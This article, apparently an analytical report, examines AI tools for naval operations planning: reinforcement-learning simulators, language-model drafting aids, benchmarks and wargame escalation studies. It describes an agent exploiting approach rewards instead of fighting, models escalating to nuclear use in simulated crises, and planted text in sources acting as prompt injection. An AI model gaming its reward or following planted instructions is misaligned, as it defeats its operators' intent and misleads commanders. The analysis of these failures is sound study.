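| Action | What the agent can do next | Turn ten degrees, speed up, launch the helicopter |
| Reward | A number that the agent receives after an action | Plus 10 when a merchant ship arrives, minus 10 when one is lost |
| Policy | A rule that gives the probability of each action in each state | The learned way of handling the frigates |

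The simulator works out the next state, usually with some chance involved. One run from start to finish is an episode. The agent starts with more or less random actions, and training gradually makes the actions that led to higher reward more likely. Its aim is to maximise the discounted return, the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + … = Σₖ γᵏ rₜ₊ₖ

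Here t is the present step, k is the number of steps after it, r is the reward at each step, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for 37 per cent of its value, and one 1,000 steps away counts for about 0.004 per cent. A victory that distant therefore has almost no direct influence on what the agent does now.

Training yields a policy, which specifies each ship's action in any state that arises. To get a course of action, the staff has to run the simulation and record what the ships do. But that record also depends on how the simulated opponent behaved in that run, and against a different move the same policy might send frigate C the other way. Someone still has to work out the phases and decision points that captains need in an order, and explain the purpose, which the policy doesn't contain.

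### AGAMOTTO's well-paid failures

*AGAMOTTO* (Corbett, 2026), a paper from the Army Cyber Institute at West Point, gives unusually complete figures for this method, although it deals with soldiers and not ships. It describes a US Army prototype that would let the leader of a small unit rehearse a plan in simulation or have software propose one. In the experiment, a squad of about ten soldiers had to attack and destroy an enemy squad of the same size in a digital copy of Razish, a mock village at a training centre in California. The learning agent received only its own position and the expected position of its objective.

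Corbett allowed six hours for an answer, roughly the time a small unit has to plan, and used a desktop computer costing $4,000 to $5,000. The simulation ran at 50 times normal speed. These were the rewards:

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Enemy squad destroyed; episode ends in success | +5 |
| Own squad destroyed; episode ends in failure | −5 |
| One enemy soldier killed | +0.45 |
| One of the squad's own soldiers killed | −0.50 |
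| A decision that brings the squad closer to the enemy | +0.002 |
| A decision that takes it farther away | −0.0008 |
| Collision with an obstacle | −0.002 |
| 5,000 steps reached; episode ends | 0 |

He trained a baseline version and four variants, each with one setting changed. The average rewards come from the second half of training.

| Version | Average reward | Training time (minutes) | Enemy kills per episode | Own losses per episode |
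|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 7.75 | 228.9 | 0 | 0 |
| No bonus for exploring | 8.20 | 155.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Slower learning rate | 1.77 | 209.1 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Shorter horizon | 8.66 | 211.6 | 0 | 0 |
| No rewards for individual deaths | 2.04 | 211.0 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

All five versions finished within the time limit, but the three with the highest rewards never killed an enemy. The only version that killed any had one of the lowest average rewards, though its total isn't fully comparable because Corbett had removed some of the rewards. It is unclear from the table whether a "kill" is one soldier or a whole squad. Either way, Corbett judged that no version met the standard for a successful attack.

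The reward values suggest a reason. A squad that gets closer to the enemy at every one of 5,000 decisions receives a reward of 5,000 × 0.002 = 10, while destroying the enemy without loss gives 5 + 10 × 0.45 = 9.5. Walking towards the enemy for a whole episode can therefore bring a larger reward than winning. This calculation is an inference from Corbett's figures, not a finding of his paper, and it assumes one decision per step.

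The reported averages fit this. When nobody is killed, the squad can earn reward only by moving closer, so an average of 7.75 requires at least 3,875 such moves per episode. The squad can also earn reward without making lasting progress. Each step forward earns 0.002 and each step back loses 0.0008, so alternating the two 2,500 times earns 3 points.

A squad that wins keeps the points it earned on the way, so approaching for half the episode and then winning would bring 5 + 9.5 = 14.5 points, more than avoiding the fight. But an attack can fail, and a squad that is wiped out loses 5 + 10 × 0.5 = 10 points. At the halfway point, a squad that avoids the fight can earn up to 5 more points. If p is the chance of winning, attacking is better only when 9.5p − 10(1 − p) is greater than 5, which means a chance above 77 per cent. An untrained squad facing an equal enemy is unlikely to have that high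 a chance.

Discounting weakens part of this argument. Corbett set the discount factor γ at 0.99, so even an endless run of approach rewards is worth only 0.002 / (1 − 0.99) = 0.2. A squad already in contact should then attack whenever its chance of winning is above about 52 per cent. From 1,000 decisions away, however, a perfect victory is worth about 0.0004, less than the 0.002 for a single step forward. The agent therefore has good reason to walk for the small rewards, but almost no reason to reach the fight in which it might learn to win.

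Corbett suggests that training very likely converged early on a local optimum and missed the better paths that a leader planning by hand might find. This is compatible with the arithmetic, since a steady reward for approaching can create such an optimum. But the two explanations call for different fixes. If exploration is the problem, the agent needs more varied experience or better examples, whereas more experience may only make it better at approaching if the rewards are at fault. The results give some support to the rewards explanation, because removing the exploration bonus did no harm and the squad still never fought. They cannot settle the question, since no version changed the approach reward.

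A designer could add a reward for each metre gained and subtract the same amount for each metre lost. Moving back and forth would then add nothing to the total, and the total reward for approaching could never exceed the reward for covering the starting distance to the enemy. A small penalty for each step would also discourage delay. Corbett mentions such a penalty in his text, but the published reward table does not include one.

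Corbett next proposes starting from the leader's own plan. One method would train the software to imitate the plan. Another, advantage-weighted actor-critic, would imitate the parts that score well and try to improve the rest. Corbett had not tested either method. Both should save time, because the agent would not start by moving at random across a huge training area. But they would also make the software more likely to refine the leader's plan than to produce a different kind of plan, which would make it less useful to a naval staff looking for real alternatives.

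A naval version could fail in the same way. If designers reward a frigate for every minute it stays close to the merchant ships, it may learn to stay close while the boats attack. The score would still be high, so the staff has to check the outcome it cares about, such as how many merchant ships arrived.

### GhostPlay@Sea

Germany has taken reinforcement learning to naval combat in a research project called GhostPlay@Sea. It extends GhostPlay, which began in 2021 with simulated fighting on land and in the air. Money comes from dtec.bw, a technology programme of the German armed forces, according to thyssenkrupp Marine Systems (2025), whose marine electronics division, Atlas Elektronik, leads the consortium. Rozouvan, in *Atlas Elektronik takes lead on GhostPlay@SEA naval simulation project*, lists what the partners contribute:

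| Partner | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Atlas Elektronik | Sensors, weapons and uncrewed systems; help with simulation |
| Hensoldt | Sensor models |
| Rheinmetall Electronics | Knowledge of surface weapons, drones and ammunition |
| 21strategies | The AI software that makes the decisions |
| Borchert Consulting & Research | Conflict analysis and scenarios |
| Helmut Schmidt University, Hamburg | Research to keep the scenarios realistic |
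| NATO's centre of excellence for confined and shallow waters | Operational requirements and scenarios |

The partners put most emphasis on the simulated opponent. In older combat simulations, a person usually has to script the enemy's main moves, which takes so long that analysts run few different scenarios. *Are You REDy?*, an article about the project's methods, argues that planners are then surprised through their own neglect, because they based the enemy on their own expectations. In GhostPlay, the opponent learns as well. Training of this kind generally improves the defenders against the current attackers, then the attackers against the improved defenders, and repeats the cycle. This should eliminate tactics that work only against a passive enemy.

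Borchert, Brandlhuber and Schaal, in *Erfolg braucht Taktik* ("success needs tactics"), say that results calculated by computer from individual scenarios are free from analysts' estimates, which may be biased. This is only partly right, because a learning opponent can find moves that no analyst scripted, but analysts still choose its weapons, sensors, possible actions and rewards. If they leave mines out of the simulation, for example, neither side can lay them. Defense News' *German military's metaverse promises virtual foes with an AI punch* (2023) reported that the developers could model enemy weapons from open sources and that old East German military handbooks had helped them understand Russian tactics. Germany and Ukraine have since signed a declaration of intent on sharing defence data, but Monroy (2026), in *First test*, found no sign that battlefield data had yet reached Germany.

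The partners presented their naval results at a demonstration day in Berlin in November 2026, as hartpunkt's *Forschungsprojekt GhostPlay zeigt Vorteile bei KI-gestützter Taktikentwicklung* (2026) reported. According to Monroy, they had run more than 5,000 simulations combining crewed ships with uncrewed boats, reconnaissance drones and attack drones, and had varied the equipment and weapons between scenarios. The partners said the AI worked out complex swarm tactics and an order of attack without help. It treated armed speedboats as the greatest danger and dealt with them first, and it stopped using weapons that had proved ineffective.

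Defense.info's *Integration Over Numbers* (2026) reports as its main finding that results depended less on the number or quality of the platforms than on how their capabilities worked together. The earlier land and air study by Borchert, Brandlhuber and Schaal had a similar result. Over more than 1.2 million runs, a swarm of 12 to 16 drones that divided up its tasks was more likely to succeed than 100 drones that could not. This agreement is encouraging, but the studies are not independent because they came from overlapping teams and the same line of simulation. The 2026 study's 5,000 runs may also leave few for each combination of equipment.

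### Did defence really fail?

According to Monroy, the earlier study *Thinking before sinking* (Borchert, Brandlhuber and Dzaack, 2025) found that a purely defensive posture often failed, while an early, coordinated attack on the threats sharply raised the success rate. Monroy reports this finding alongside the Berlin presentation, but it should not be read as a result of the 5,000 runs.

*Thinking Before Sinking* (Livsey, 2025), a review of that study in the British journal *Naval Review*, describes a frigate escorting a tanker past fast attack craft, with a separate AI agent controlling each vessel. Both sides improved as they repeated the encounter. The attackers learned not to all chase the same target, and the frigate manoeuvred aggressively and fired first at the more dangerous craft. Livsey thought the work worth taking seriously because the agents could do something roughly comparable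 to what people do, though less well.

Livsey's objections bear directly on the claim about defence. The frigate appeared to have no missiles, only a medium gun and some short-range guns. He thought competent attackers would certainly have beaten it, but these attackers closed in with little regard for the range of their weapons. One that carried missiles with a range of 150 miles came near enough for the frigate's short-range guns to destroy it. Livsey judged that most of the runs would have earned a trainee warfare officer a clear fail.

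Aggression was bound to look good under these conditions. The frigate had no defensive missiles, so it had little to gain by waiting for an attack, and the attackers came within range of its guns, which made going out to meet them effective. Against craft that fired from long range, the same charge might only have taken the frigate away from the tanker. The escort table shows the same effect in a simpler case. If the boats in training always wait ahead, the agent learns to send C ahead and scores 90 per cent, but its results do not show that it would score only 60 per cent against boats that come from behind.

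The rules of engagement could have pushed the result in the same direction. Livsey could not tell what they were, and the agents seemed to decide for themselves when to open fire. Firing first gave an advantage in the scenario, but its political consequences were unclear. At sea, an early attack might start a war or hit a fishing boat. As with weapon assignment, the agent will hold back only if someone has added a penalty for such outcomes.

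The finding may still be right. Wayne Hughes, who wrote a standard work on fleet tactics, called all fleet operations based on defensive tactics "conceptually deficient", in a passage quoted in an article from CIMSEC, a maritime security organisation. He reached that view without this simulator, which makes the finding more plausible. However, the article suggests that AI may soften his conclusion, since cheap uncrewed vehicles could jam and deceive an attacker. The case for early attack would be much stronger if it still won in a fairer test that gave the frigate realistic missiles, made the attackers use their range, and penalised both sides for firing at the wrong contact.

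### From the simulator to the sea

The tactics an agent learns depend on the simulator it trains in. In AGAMOTTO's simulator, soldiers could not enter buildings or call for artillery, and the squad moved in fixed formations. An agent trained there could never learn to occupy a house, even if that were the best plan. A naval simulator might similarly omit stale tracks, jammed radios, a helicopter that won't start, or a merchant captain who refuses to turn.

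When an optimiser uses a simulator, the simulator's mistakes do more damage than its omissions. If the software slightly underestimates how far away a radar can detect a frigate seen from the side, a human player might never notice, but an agent that plays thousands of episodes will probably learn to rely on approaching side-on. Search programs have the same weakness, because the top plan in a long list often ranks first partly through error. If 100 plans are equally good, and the model misjudges each one independently with a standard deviation of five percentage points, the top-ranked plan will look about 12 points better than it is.

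Adding detail to a simulation doesn't always help, since every extra detail is another thing the modellers can get wrong. Livsey approved of the German team keeping the first simulation fairly coarse so that the agents would not learn from quirks of the software. Developers can also vary uncertain values, such as radar range or radio delay, between runs, so that a tactic has to work across the whole spread of values. This protects only against uncertainties that somebody has thought of, and it may produce more cautious tactics.

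Trials with real equipment are the stronger check. The GhostPlay team had professional drone pilots fly in its simulator to test the flight models. In May 2024 it transferred parts of a learned tactic to a real drone swarm for a live demonstration, which Borchert, Brandlhuber and Schaal describe as successful. The demonstration showed that the software could control real aircraft, but it did not test the tactic against an enemy trying to defeat it.

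The partners said in Berlin that a first test for the naval project had taken place off Denmark. Monroy reports that it is unclear which technology they tested. It could have been the learned tactics, the communications between uncrewed boats, or a single sensor. Only a test of the tactics would show whether behaviour learned in the simulator works at sea.

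## Courses of action drafted by language models

A policy learned in a simulator can steer ships, but it doesn't contain the phases, decision points and purpose that captains need in an order. Language models can write every part of a course of action within seconds, in the format a staff uses, but they don't calculate whether the ships could carry it out.

A language model is software that generates text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. From the text so far, it computes a probability for each possible next token, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats. Multiplying these probabilities together gives the probability of a whole plan:

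P(plan | prompt) = Πₙ P(tokenₙ | prompt, token₁, …, tokenₙ₋₁)

The prompt is the text the model starts with, and n is the number of tokens in the plan. The formula has no terms for distance, speed or fuel level, so a plan gets these right only if the prompt and the model's training make the right words likely. Most systems select tokens partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different plans.

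### From orders to a draft

To plan the escort through the strait, the software first needs relevant text from the higher commander's directive, the rules of engagement, national caveats and doctrine. These documents are often too long for one prompt, so a search program selects passages from them. It typically turns the planning question and each passage into lists of numbers, which are similar when the subjects are similar, and picks the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's.

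The search can miss the passage that matters most. The caveat that keeps frigate C out of territorial waters may be in an annex that doesn't mention the strait. If the search doesn't return that annex, the model may well propose sending C to the far exit. Putting hard limits into every prompt is safer than relying on the search to find them.

The tactical picture also has to be converted into text, usually a list of tracks with their identities, positions, courses and speeds. The model can't distinguish an old or doubtful track from a reliable one unless the list includes when each track was last detected and the confidence level of its identification.

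The prompt then specifies a set number of options with fixed fields, such as unit, task, place and start time. Other programs can read and check these fields. In the invented example below, C's top speed is 28 knots.

| Task in the draft | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| C goes from the entrance to the far exit in four hours | 120 nautical miles in four hours is 30 knots | Impossible |
| C waits at the far exit | Position against the boundary in the caveat | Forbidden |
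| A's helicopter searches for four hours without landing | It can fly for three | Needs a relief or a shorter search |
| A and B stay with the merchant ships | All hold 12 knots | Passes |

Fuel needs a separate calculation because a ship's hourly fuel use rises roughly with the cube of its speed. A frigate burns nearly three times as much fuel per hour at 28 knots as at 20, and about twice as much per mile.

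Such checks matter because the chance of an error grows with the number of assignments. If a plan has 30 hourly assignments and the model gets each one right 99 per cent of the time, with independent errors, the whole plan is correct only 74 per cent of the time. The software can return each violation to the model as text to prompt a new draft. Staff can request changes in the same way, for instance to keep a second helicopter in reserve. Every new draft has to go through all the checks again, because the model may alter a task that nobody mentioned.

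A plan can pass every check and still be poor, because none of these checks considers what the opponent might do.

### A method for each planning stage

Park, Shim and Kim (2026), in *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, argue against using one model for the whole job. They work at South Korea's defence ministry, Inha University and the country's Agency for Defense Development, and they match methods to the stages of army planning:

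| Stage | Proposed method |
|---|---|
| Mission analysis | A language model extracts the assigned tasks, the purpose and any implied tasks from orders |
| First survey of the area | Simple rules, because this step only identifies key features and sets the area's boundaries |
| Detailed study of terrain and weather | Software extracts roads, rivers and high ground from maps and combines them in layers |
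| Estimate of enemy positions | A generative model combines enemy doctrine, terrain and recent sightings |
| Course of action development | AI generates options for both sides, using enemy doctrine for the opponent |
| Course of action analysis | An AI wargame plays each option against the most likely enemy plan |
| Selection | The system compares success, losses and reliability, and explains the result |

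Park and colleagues want to use the language model mainly to analyse orders. They want to evaluate the plans by simulation, which makes sense because language models do little calculation. They also want the staff to see how the system reached each result, and they leave the final decision to the commander.

The paper's claim that current AI can generate all possible options is much too strong. Even the simplified escort had about 600 trillion possible plans after two constraints, so any program has to select a subset. The paper presents a design without an experiment, and some of the design applies only on land. For example, the software would use the doctrine of placing artillery behind high ground to estimate where unseen artillery is. An opponent's ships can position themselves far more freely in open water, although a narrow strait restricts them.

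The design uses dashed lines for estimated enemy units and solid lines for observed ones. A prompt has to state this distinction in words, or the model may plan as if the estimated units had been observed.

### COA-GPT and a successor

The US Army Research Laboratory tested COA-GPT, an early planning assistant based on a language model, in the commercial strategy game StarCraft II, modified to resemble a land battle (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024). A force of 16 units had to cross a river, destroy 17 enemy units and seize an objective.

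The assistant used OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. Its prompt contained the mission, a description of the terrain, a few lines of doctrine, and the position of every friendly and enemy unit. The assistant ordered each friendly unit either to move to a place and attack anything on the way, or to attack a particular enemy unit. The units followed these orders until the battle ended. The score rose by 10 points for each bridge crossing and each enemy unit destroyed, and fell by 10 for each retreat and each friendly unit lost.

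Goecks and Waytowich generated five plans with each version of COA-GPT and ran every plan ten times. With only text as input and no human comments, COA-GPT scored higher on average than the reinforcement learning programs. After human comments, its best version came within 3.4 per cent of a human expert's average score. COA-GPT wrote each plan in seconds, whereas the strongest of the reinforcement learning programs had trained on 112,000 simulated battles.

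The comparison with the expert overstates the assistant's ability, because some of the tactics came from a person. The researchers gave the same two comments in every test. One told both aircraft units to attack the enemy's aircraft, and the other assigned the scout to a bridge and sent most of the remaining force against the enemy artillery. The improvement shows that the model could turn instructions into orders, which is useful to a staff, but it is weaker evidence that the model could devise such tactics itself.

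The 50 runs per version came from only five plans. The game had little randomness, and the enemy followed simple scripts. COA-GPT lost more of its own units than the other programs did, and Goecks and Waytowich suggest that this was because it gave orders only once. The human expert, who could change orders throughout the game, lost the fewest units and destroyed the most enemy units.

In *IFPV* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a Chinese project mainly at Zhengzhou University, one program proposes routes, another estimates the success, losses and time of each, and a third writes timed orders for bombers and fighters. A rule-based checker sends back any violations to be fixed.

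In a two-dimensional air and ground simulator, these plans succeeded in 61 per cent of runs. Plans that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote alone succeeded in 49 per cent, and those from Alibaba's Qwen3-Max-Thinking in under 3 per cent. The 12-point lead over Gemini reflects the whole arrangement, so it doesn't show how much the checker alone contributed.

In the same experiments, results depended heavily on the simulated opponent. In the easier scenario, Qwen's plans succeeded in 67 per cent of runs when GLM-5, a general-purpose language model, controlled the enemy, but in only 4 per cent when a small model trained on that simulator did. Staff who saw only the results against GLM-5 would overrate the plans.

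### A test of mission analysis

Park and colleagues want the greatest precision in mission analysis because a mistake there spoils every later stage. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) tested twenty language models on this stage. Each model received ten to twelve documents about an invented crisis and wrote a brief of up to 3,000 words. Planning experts prepared the ten crises and 1,257 pass-or-fail requirements, and another language model graded the briefs against these requirements.

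The best model, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, got 62 per cent of the items right. Across sixteen models in the main comparison, success depended heavily on how much the brief had to add to its sources:

| What the requirement tested | Passed |
|---|---|
| A fact stated in one document | 58% |
| A conclusion from several facts | 49% |
| A judgement that no document stated | 33% |
| Limits on the operation | 72% |
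| Decision points and areas to watch | 38% |
| Information the commander still needs | 31% |

The last three rows group the requirements by planning step. In the escort example, a model with this pattern of results would probably list C's national caveat but could easily omit the decision to turn back if a merchant ship breaks down. About 60 per cent of the failures were omissions, which are hard to notice in a fluent brief. In one case the documents named seven partner governments, but the brief mentioned only "willing regional partners".

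Giving models more computing time for reasoning didn't reliably improve their briefs. Across five models, scores didn't always rise, and they changed by at most 0.08 on a scale where a perfect brief scores 1.

The benchmark has no human comparison, so it is not known whether a real staff would score 62 per cent or 90. Four trained planners who graded a sample agreed only moderately with one another, and the grading model agreed with them to about the same degree. Agreement was poorest on harmful mistakes, so the reported average of about four harmful mistakes per brief is less certain than the results on omissions. But two other grading models ranked the planning models in nearly the same order, so the ranking does not depend on one grader.

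### Thunderforge and Agent Network

Most of the MA-Bench team works at Scale AI, the American company that leads Thunderforge, a prototype for planning large military operations. The Defense Innovation Unit, which links the Pentagon with Silicon Valley, announced Thunderforge in March 2025. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that it would combine language models from Scale AI and Microsoft with Lattice, a data-sharing system from the defence company Anduril.

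According to the announcement, quoted by MeriTalk, software agents "simulate wargaming and planning scenarios and refine proposed courses of action". The first users were to be US Indo-Pacific Command and European Command, which plan for whole theatres. The tool would also help allocate resources and anticipate threats, according to Defense One's *Pentagon to build AI for war planning in Europe and Asia* (2025).

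That description is close to what Park and colleagues propose, with language models for text and simulation for testing. However, the public announcement doesn't explain how Thunderforge checks a plan, or whether its wargames include ships in any detail. No assessment of the quality of its plans appears to have been published. MA-Bench is only indirect evidence of that quality, because it tested each model with a single prompt and without simulation or other tools.

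The Pentagon launched Agent Network in June 2026 under its AI Acceleration Strategy. According to an article in War on the Rocks, a defence website, the software continuously scans intelligence and operational systems and turns what it finds into options for commanders within seconds, while people still select the targets. That would make it faster than a conventional planning staff and closer to current operations. But a few seconds leave little time to simulate an option unless the software uses very simple models. There appear to be no public figures on how good the options are or how often commanders reject them.

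US forces have reportedly used a language model, Anthropic's Claude, in real operations. Park and colleagues cite a March 2026 Washington Post report that it helped to analyse intelligence and prioritise potential targets through the Maven Smart System. Ranking targets is a narrower task than drafting a course of action, so this use doesn't show that language models can plan a naval operation.

### Invented facts and planted text

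A language model can invent a ship, a fuel figure or a rule of engagement because the words fit the rest of the text. In the MA-Bench results, only 1.6 per cent of the failures were classed as incorrect or unsupported content, but that figure may be too low because the grading model never saw the source documents. It would miss an invented detail unless one of the requirements happened to cover it.

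The benchmark is more informative about a related mistake, in which a model presents an uncertain report as fact. It includes traps such as a report that the brief should not treat as confirmed. In the part of the brief that lists known facts, models made the mistake the graders were looking for 44 per cent of the time.

In the escort, a model might rewrite "a fishing crew reported two armed boats near the exit" as "two armed boats hold the exit". Software can reduce this risk by linking every fact in the draft to a source passage and its confidence level. Someone still has to read the passage, because a model can cite a real source that doesn't support the claim.

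An opponent can also plant misleading text in a source. A language model receives its instructions and its source material as one stream of text, so a sentence in a captured document or on a public website can act as an instruction even though the staff included it only as evidence. Such a sentence might make the model ignore a report or prefer one option. Developers can reduce the problem, but not remove it, by labeling outside material, training models not to follow commands in it, and limiting what the software may do without approval.

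Range and fuel checks don't detect planted text, since a feasible plan can still be the one the opponent wants. Staff could run the prompt again without the outside documents and examine what changed. That wouldn't expose false sensor data. The article in War on the Rocks warns that decoys and fake signals can mislead a headquarters without anyone touching its software. Good results with clean data are therefore weak evidence of how a tool will perform in a real operation. In DASH, a US Air Force planning experiment, the vendor of the most successful tool had prepared the data beforehand.

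### Language models in simulated crises

Much of the published evidence on how readily language models recommend force comes from simulated crises between states. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues found that most of the models they tested escalated. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) reports that in their study some models entered arms races, nuclear use was rare, and sudden escalation followed no reliable pattern. Also in 2024, Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with national security experts in a US–China wargame without nuclear options. They concluded that the models could be more aggressive than the experts and that changes in the scenario strongly affected the models.

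Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, ran longer games. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games, with a total of 329 turns. Each turn, a model assessed the situation and forecast the opponent's move. It then announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announced intention. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and both sides moved at the same time. The game occasionally replaced a choice with a more aggressive one to represent an accident.

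| Model | Reached tactical nuclear use | Reached strategic nuclear threats | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

GPT-5.2 reached all-out war only through accidents, after choosing less extreme nuclear actions, whereas Gemini once chose it deliberately. No model chose any of the eight concessions, even when losing. The samples are small, though. Each model played a side only 14 times, counting both sides of its game against itself, so 86 per cent means 12 out of 14.

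GPT-5.2 reached tactical nuclear use in 17 per cent of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a deadline. Payne acknowledges that only particular scenarios had deadlines, so something else in those scenarios may explain part of the difference.

These figures don't measure how likely a naval planning aid is to recommend an attack. The models were playing national leaders in a game with a winner and a loser, and one side's profile described its leader as tolerant of risk. They had no staff to question them and no rules of engagement from a higher authority. No human players took part in the tournament, so the results don't show whether people would have chosen differently under the same rules.

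### Wording and stated reasons

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) followed Payne's work with a much simpler test. Nine models each advised a country on a single move in a fictional conflict, after nine fixed rounds of escalation. In the scenario, a nuclear strike would win at once, and the opponent could not retaliate. Touchent told the models in the prompt that their leaders expected to win, and didn't mention civilians or ethics. He ran each combination of model, situation and language 30 times.

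When its country was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the strike in 40 per cent of English runs and none of the Japanese or French ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate rose from 53 per cent in English to 100 per cent in French. GPT-5.2 chose the strike in at least 93 per cent of runs in every language and situation.

Touchent then added an instruction to the English prompt for Sonnet to write all its analysis in English, and the strike rate rose from 40 to 93 per cent. When Touchent changed the instruction to require analysis in Japanese, with the rest of the prompt still in English, the rate was 37 per cent.

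This matters for a multinational staff that works in English while some members consult documents or software in their own languages. A translated prompt could yield different advice even if every officer agreed the translation was accurate. The experiment doesn't show how much the advice would differ, because its prompt left out the law and ethics that naval orders normally include. Touchent also described the decision as a move in a board game, since some models refused to answer when asked directly.

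Sonnet's explanations seemed to match its choices. In English, only one of the 13 answers that used moral language chose the strike, compared with 11 of the 17 that did not. But Touchent picked the list of moral words after reading the answers, and accepts that the association does not prove that the moral argument caused the restraint. Something else in the prompt might have made both more likely.

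Staff can test a stated reason by changing the fact it relies on. Suppose a draft keeps frigate B beside the merchant ships "because one of its engines is unreliable". Staff could remove the engine report and run the prompt ten times. If B stays in the same place every time, the engine probably wasn't the deciding factor. Several runs are necessary because repeating a crisis prompt can change the decision, as *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* notes from earlier work.

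They could test the wording in the same way. The escort's purpose includes a deadline of Thursday evening, and Payne's results are a reason to check whether the model proposes an earlier attack when the deadline is included. The commander should know if removing the deadline changes the recommended use of force even though nothing else in the plan depends on the deadline. None of these crisis studies tested advice on stationing frigates or defending merchant ships, so only naval tests of this kind can show how large the problem is at sea.

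### When the link to shore fails

Many of the most capable language models run in large data centres, which a warship can reach only by radio or satellite. In *What a Destroyer XO Should Demand from Onboard AI in 2027* (2026), Babick argues that a ship's AI must run locally, on hardware approved for the ship. He writes from the viewpoint of the executive officer, the ship's second in command.

Babick argues that cloud-based AI is a peacetime tool presented as a warfighting one. A ship's bandwidth is limited and intermittent even without an opponent. Satellite positions, equipment faults and jamming can all cut the link, and a ship may stop transmitting to avoid revealing its position. The crew might therefore lose the software just when the fighting starts.

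This argument is convincing for software that a crew needs during a fight, but less so for a task-force staff preparing a plan days ahead. The staff could use a larger model ashore and take the finished plan to sea. A ship keeping radio silence may still receive messages, including a revised plan. The crew needs a local model if it has to change the plan itself while cut off.

A model running on the ship needs enough memory for its parameters, the numbers set during training. At two bytes each, 7 billion parameters take up 14 gigabytes. Compressing them to half a byte each reduces that to 3.5 gigabytes, usually with some loss of quality. A model with a trillion parameters would still need about 500 gigabytes after the same compression. The ship must also power and cool the hardware and leave computing capacity for other systems.

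Small models can already do limited military jobs offline. *Data Analysis and Performance Evaluation of Simulation Deduction Based on LLMs* (2025) describes MilChat, which uses an adapted model of about 7 billion parameters to answer questions about enemy equipment, but looking up equipment is much easier than writing a plan.

The MA-Bench results give a rough idea of how much worse plans might be if a ship ran a model on its own computers. GLM-5.3, the best model with published parameters, which others can therefore run themselves, had a weighted score of 0.505, compared with 0.574 for Muse Spark. The gap is small enough to be partly chance. But a model with published parameters may still be too large for a frigate. Comparisons within product families give a better idea of the effect of size. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 0.05 below the larger V4-Pro, and Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0.12 below Opus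 5. Scores for the sixteen models in the main comparison ranged from 0.30 to 0.57. No published study appears to compare large and small models on naval plans.

A provider's content filter can also interrupt a hosted model. In the benchmark, Claude Fable 5.1's filter cut off nine of its briefs partway through, including every brief for one of the ten crises. A navy that runs a published model on its own hardware avoids an outside provider's filter, but must then decide for itself what the model should refuse.

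A small model trained for one narrow task can outperform a larger general-purpose one. Huang and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters to predict how units would move in their simulator. Its average error was 0.18, compared with 0.95 for the best general-purpose model and 6.05 for a general-purpose model with 32 billion parameters. The small model had the advantage of training on data from the same simulator, and predicting movement isn't the same as planning. Still, a small model trained to extract tasks from orders and turn officers' requests into structured changes might work well on a ship.

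The programs that check speed, fuel, endurance and boundaries don't need a language model and can run on an ordinary computer, so a crew cut off from shore could use them to test a plan that an officer wrote by hand. Crews should also practise with the smaller model, because drafts from the larger one ashore would mislead them about how many mistakes to expect at sea.

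## How options are compared and ranked

After the speed, fuel and boundary checks, a task-group staff may have several plans left, some from software and some from its own officers. Ranking software turns them into a recommendation in four steps. It removes plans that nobody could or should carry out, tests the rest against possible enemy responses, scores the results against the commander's criteria, and sorts the plans by score. The arithmetic is simple, but it depends on numbers that people have to choose, such as the likelihood of each enemy response and the weight of each criterion.

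In a hypothetical case, a frigate has to escort a tanker along a coast where an adversary keeps armed boats. The frigate can sail now, wait a day for a second frigate, or take a longer route. The staff scores each plan out of 100 against each of two possible enemy responses.

| Plan | Adversary stays passive | Adversary is hostile |
|---|---|---|
| Transit now | 80 | 30 |
| Wait for a second frigate | 60 | 60 |
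| Take the longer route | 50 | 70 |

The staff expects a hostile adversary to gather its boats on the direct route, which would leave the longer one clear. A passive adversary would keep the boats spread along both routes, where they would slow shipping without attacking it.

### Screening

The *Maritime Staff Reference Guide* (2025), a handbook from the US Naval War College's College of Maritime Operational Warfare, gives planners five tests for a course of action. The last column below, which is not from the guide, is an estimate of what software could check.

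| Test | Question | What software could check |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable | Does the plan accomplish the mission and meet the commander's intent? | Whether every essential task has a ship |
| Feasible | Are there enough forces, time and space? | Speed, fuel, availability |
| Acceptable | Is the gain worth the cost, and is the plan lawful and politically supportable? | Only the limits that someone has written as rules |
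| Distinguishable | Does it differ enough from the other plans? | Differences in route, timing and tasks |
| Complete | Does it cover who, what, where, when, how and why? | Empty fields |

Even feasibility can depend on information from outside the escort. Johnson and colleagues point out that other missions may need the same ship at the same time or later. If the second frigate is already protecting another group, waiting for it isn't feasible, but a program with data only on the escort would still give that plan 60.

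The program can also drop a plan if another plan dominates it, that is, scores at least as well against every enemy response and better against at least one. According to *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026), decision theorists agree on this rule, and the hard part is choosing among the remaining plans. None of the three escort plans dominates another.

### Expected score

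A plan's expected score is the average of its scores, with each one weighted by the probability of that enemy response. If q is the probability that the adversary is hostile:

expected score = (1 − q) × score if passive + q × score if hostile

This gives 80 − 50q for transiting now, 60 for waiting, and 50 + 20q for the longer route.

| Probability of hostility | Transit now | Wait | Longer route | Best plan |
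|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 65 | 60 | 56 | Transit now |
| 40% | 60 | 60 | 58 | Transit now or wait |
| 45% | 57.5 | 60 | 59 | Wait |
| 50% | 55 | 60 | 60 | Wait or longer route |
| 60% | 50 | 60 | 62 | Longer route |

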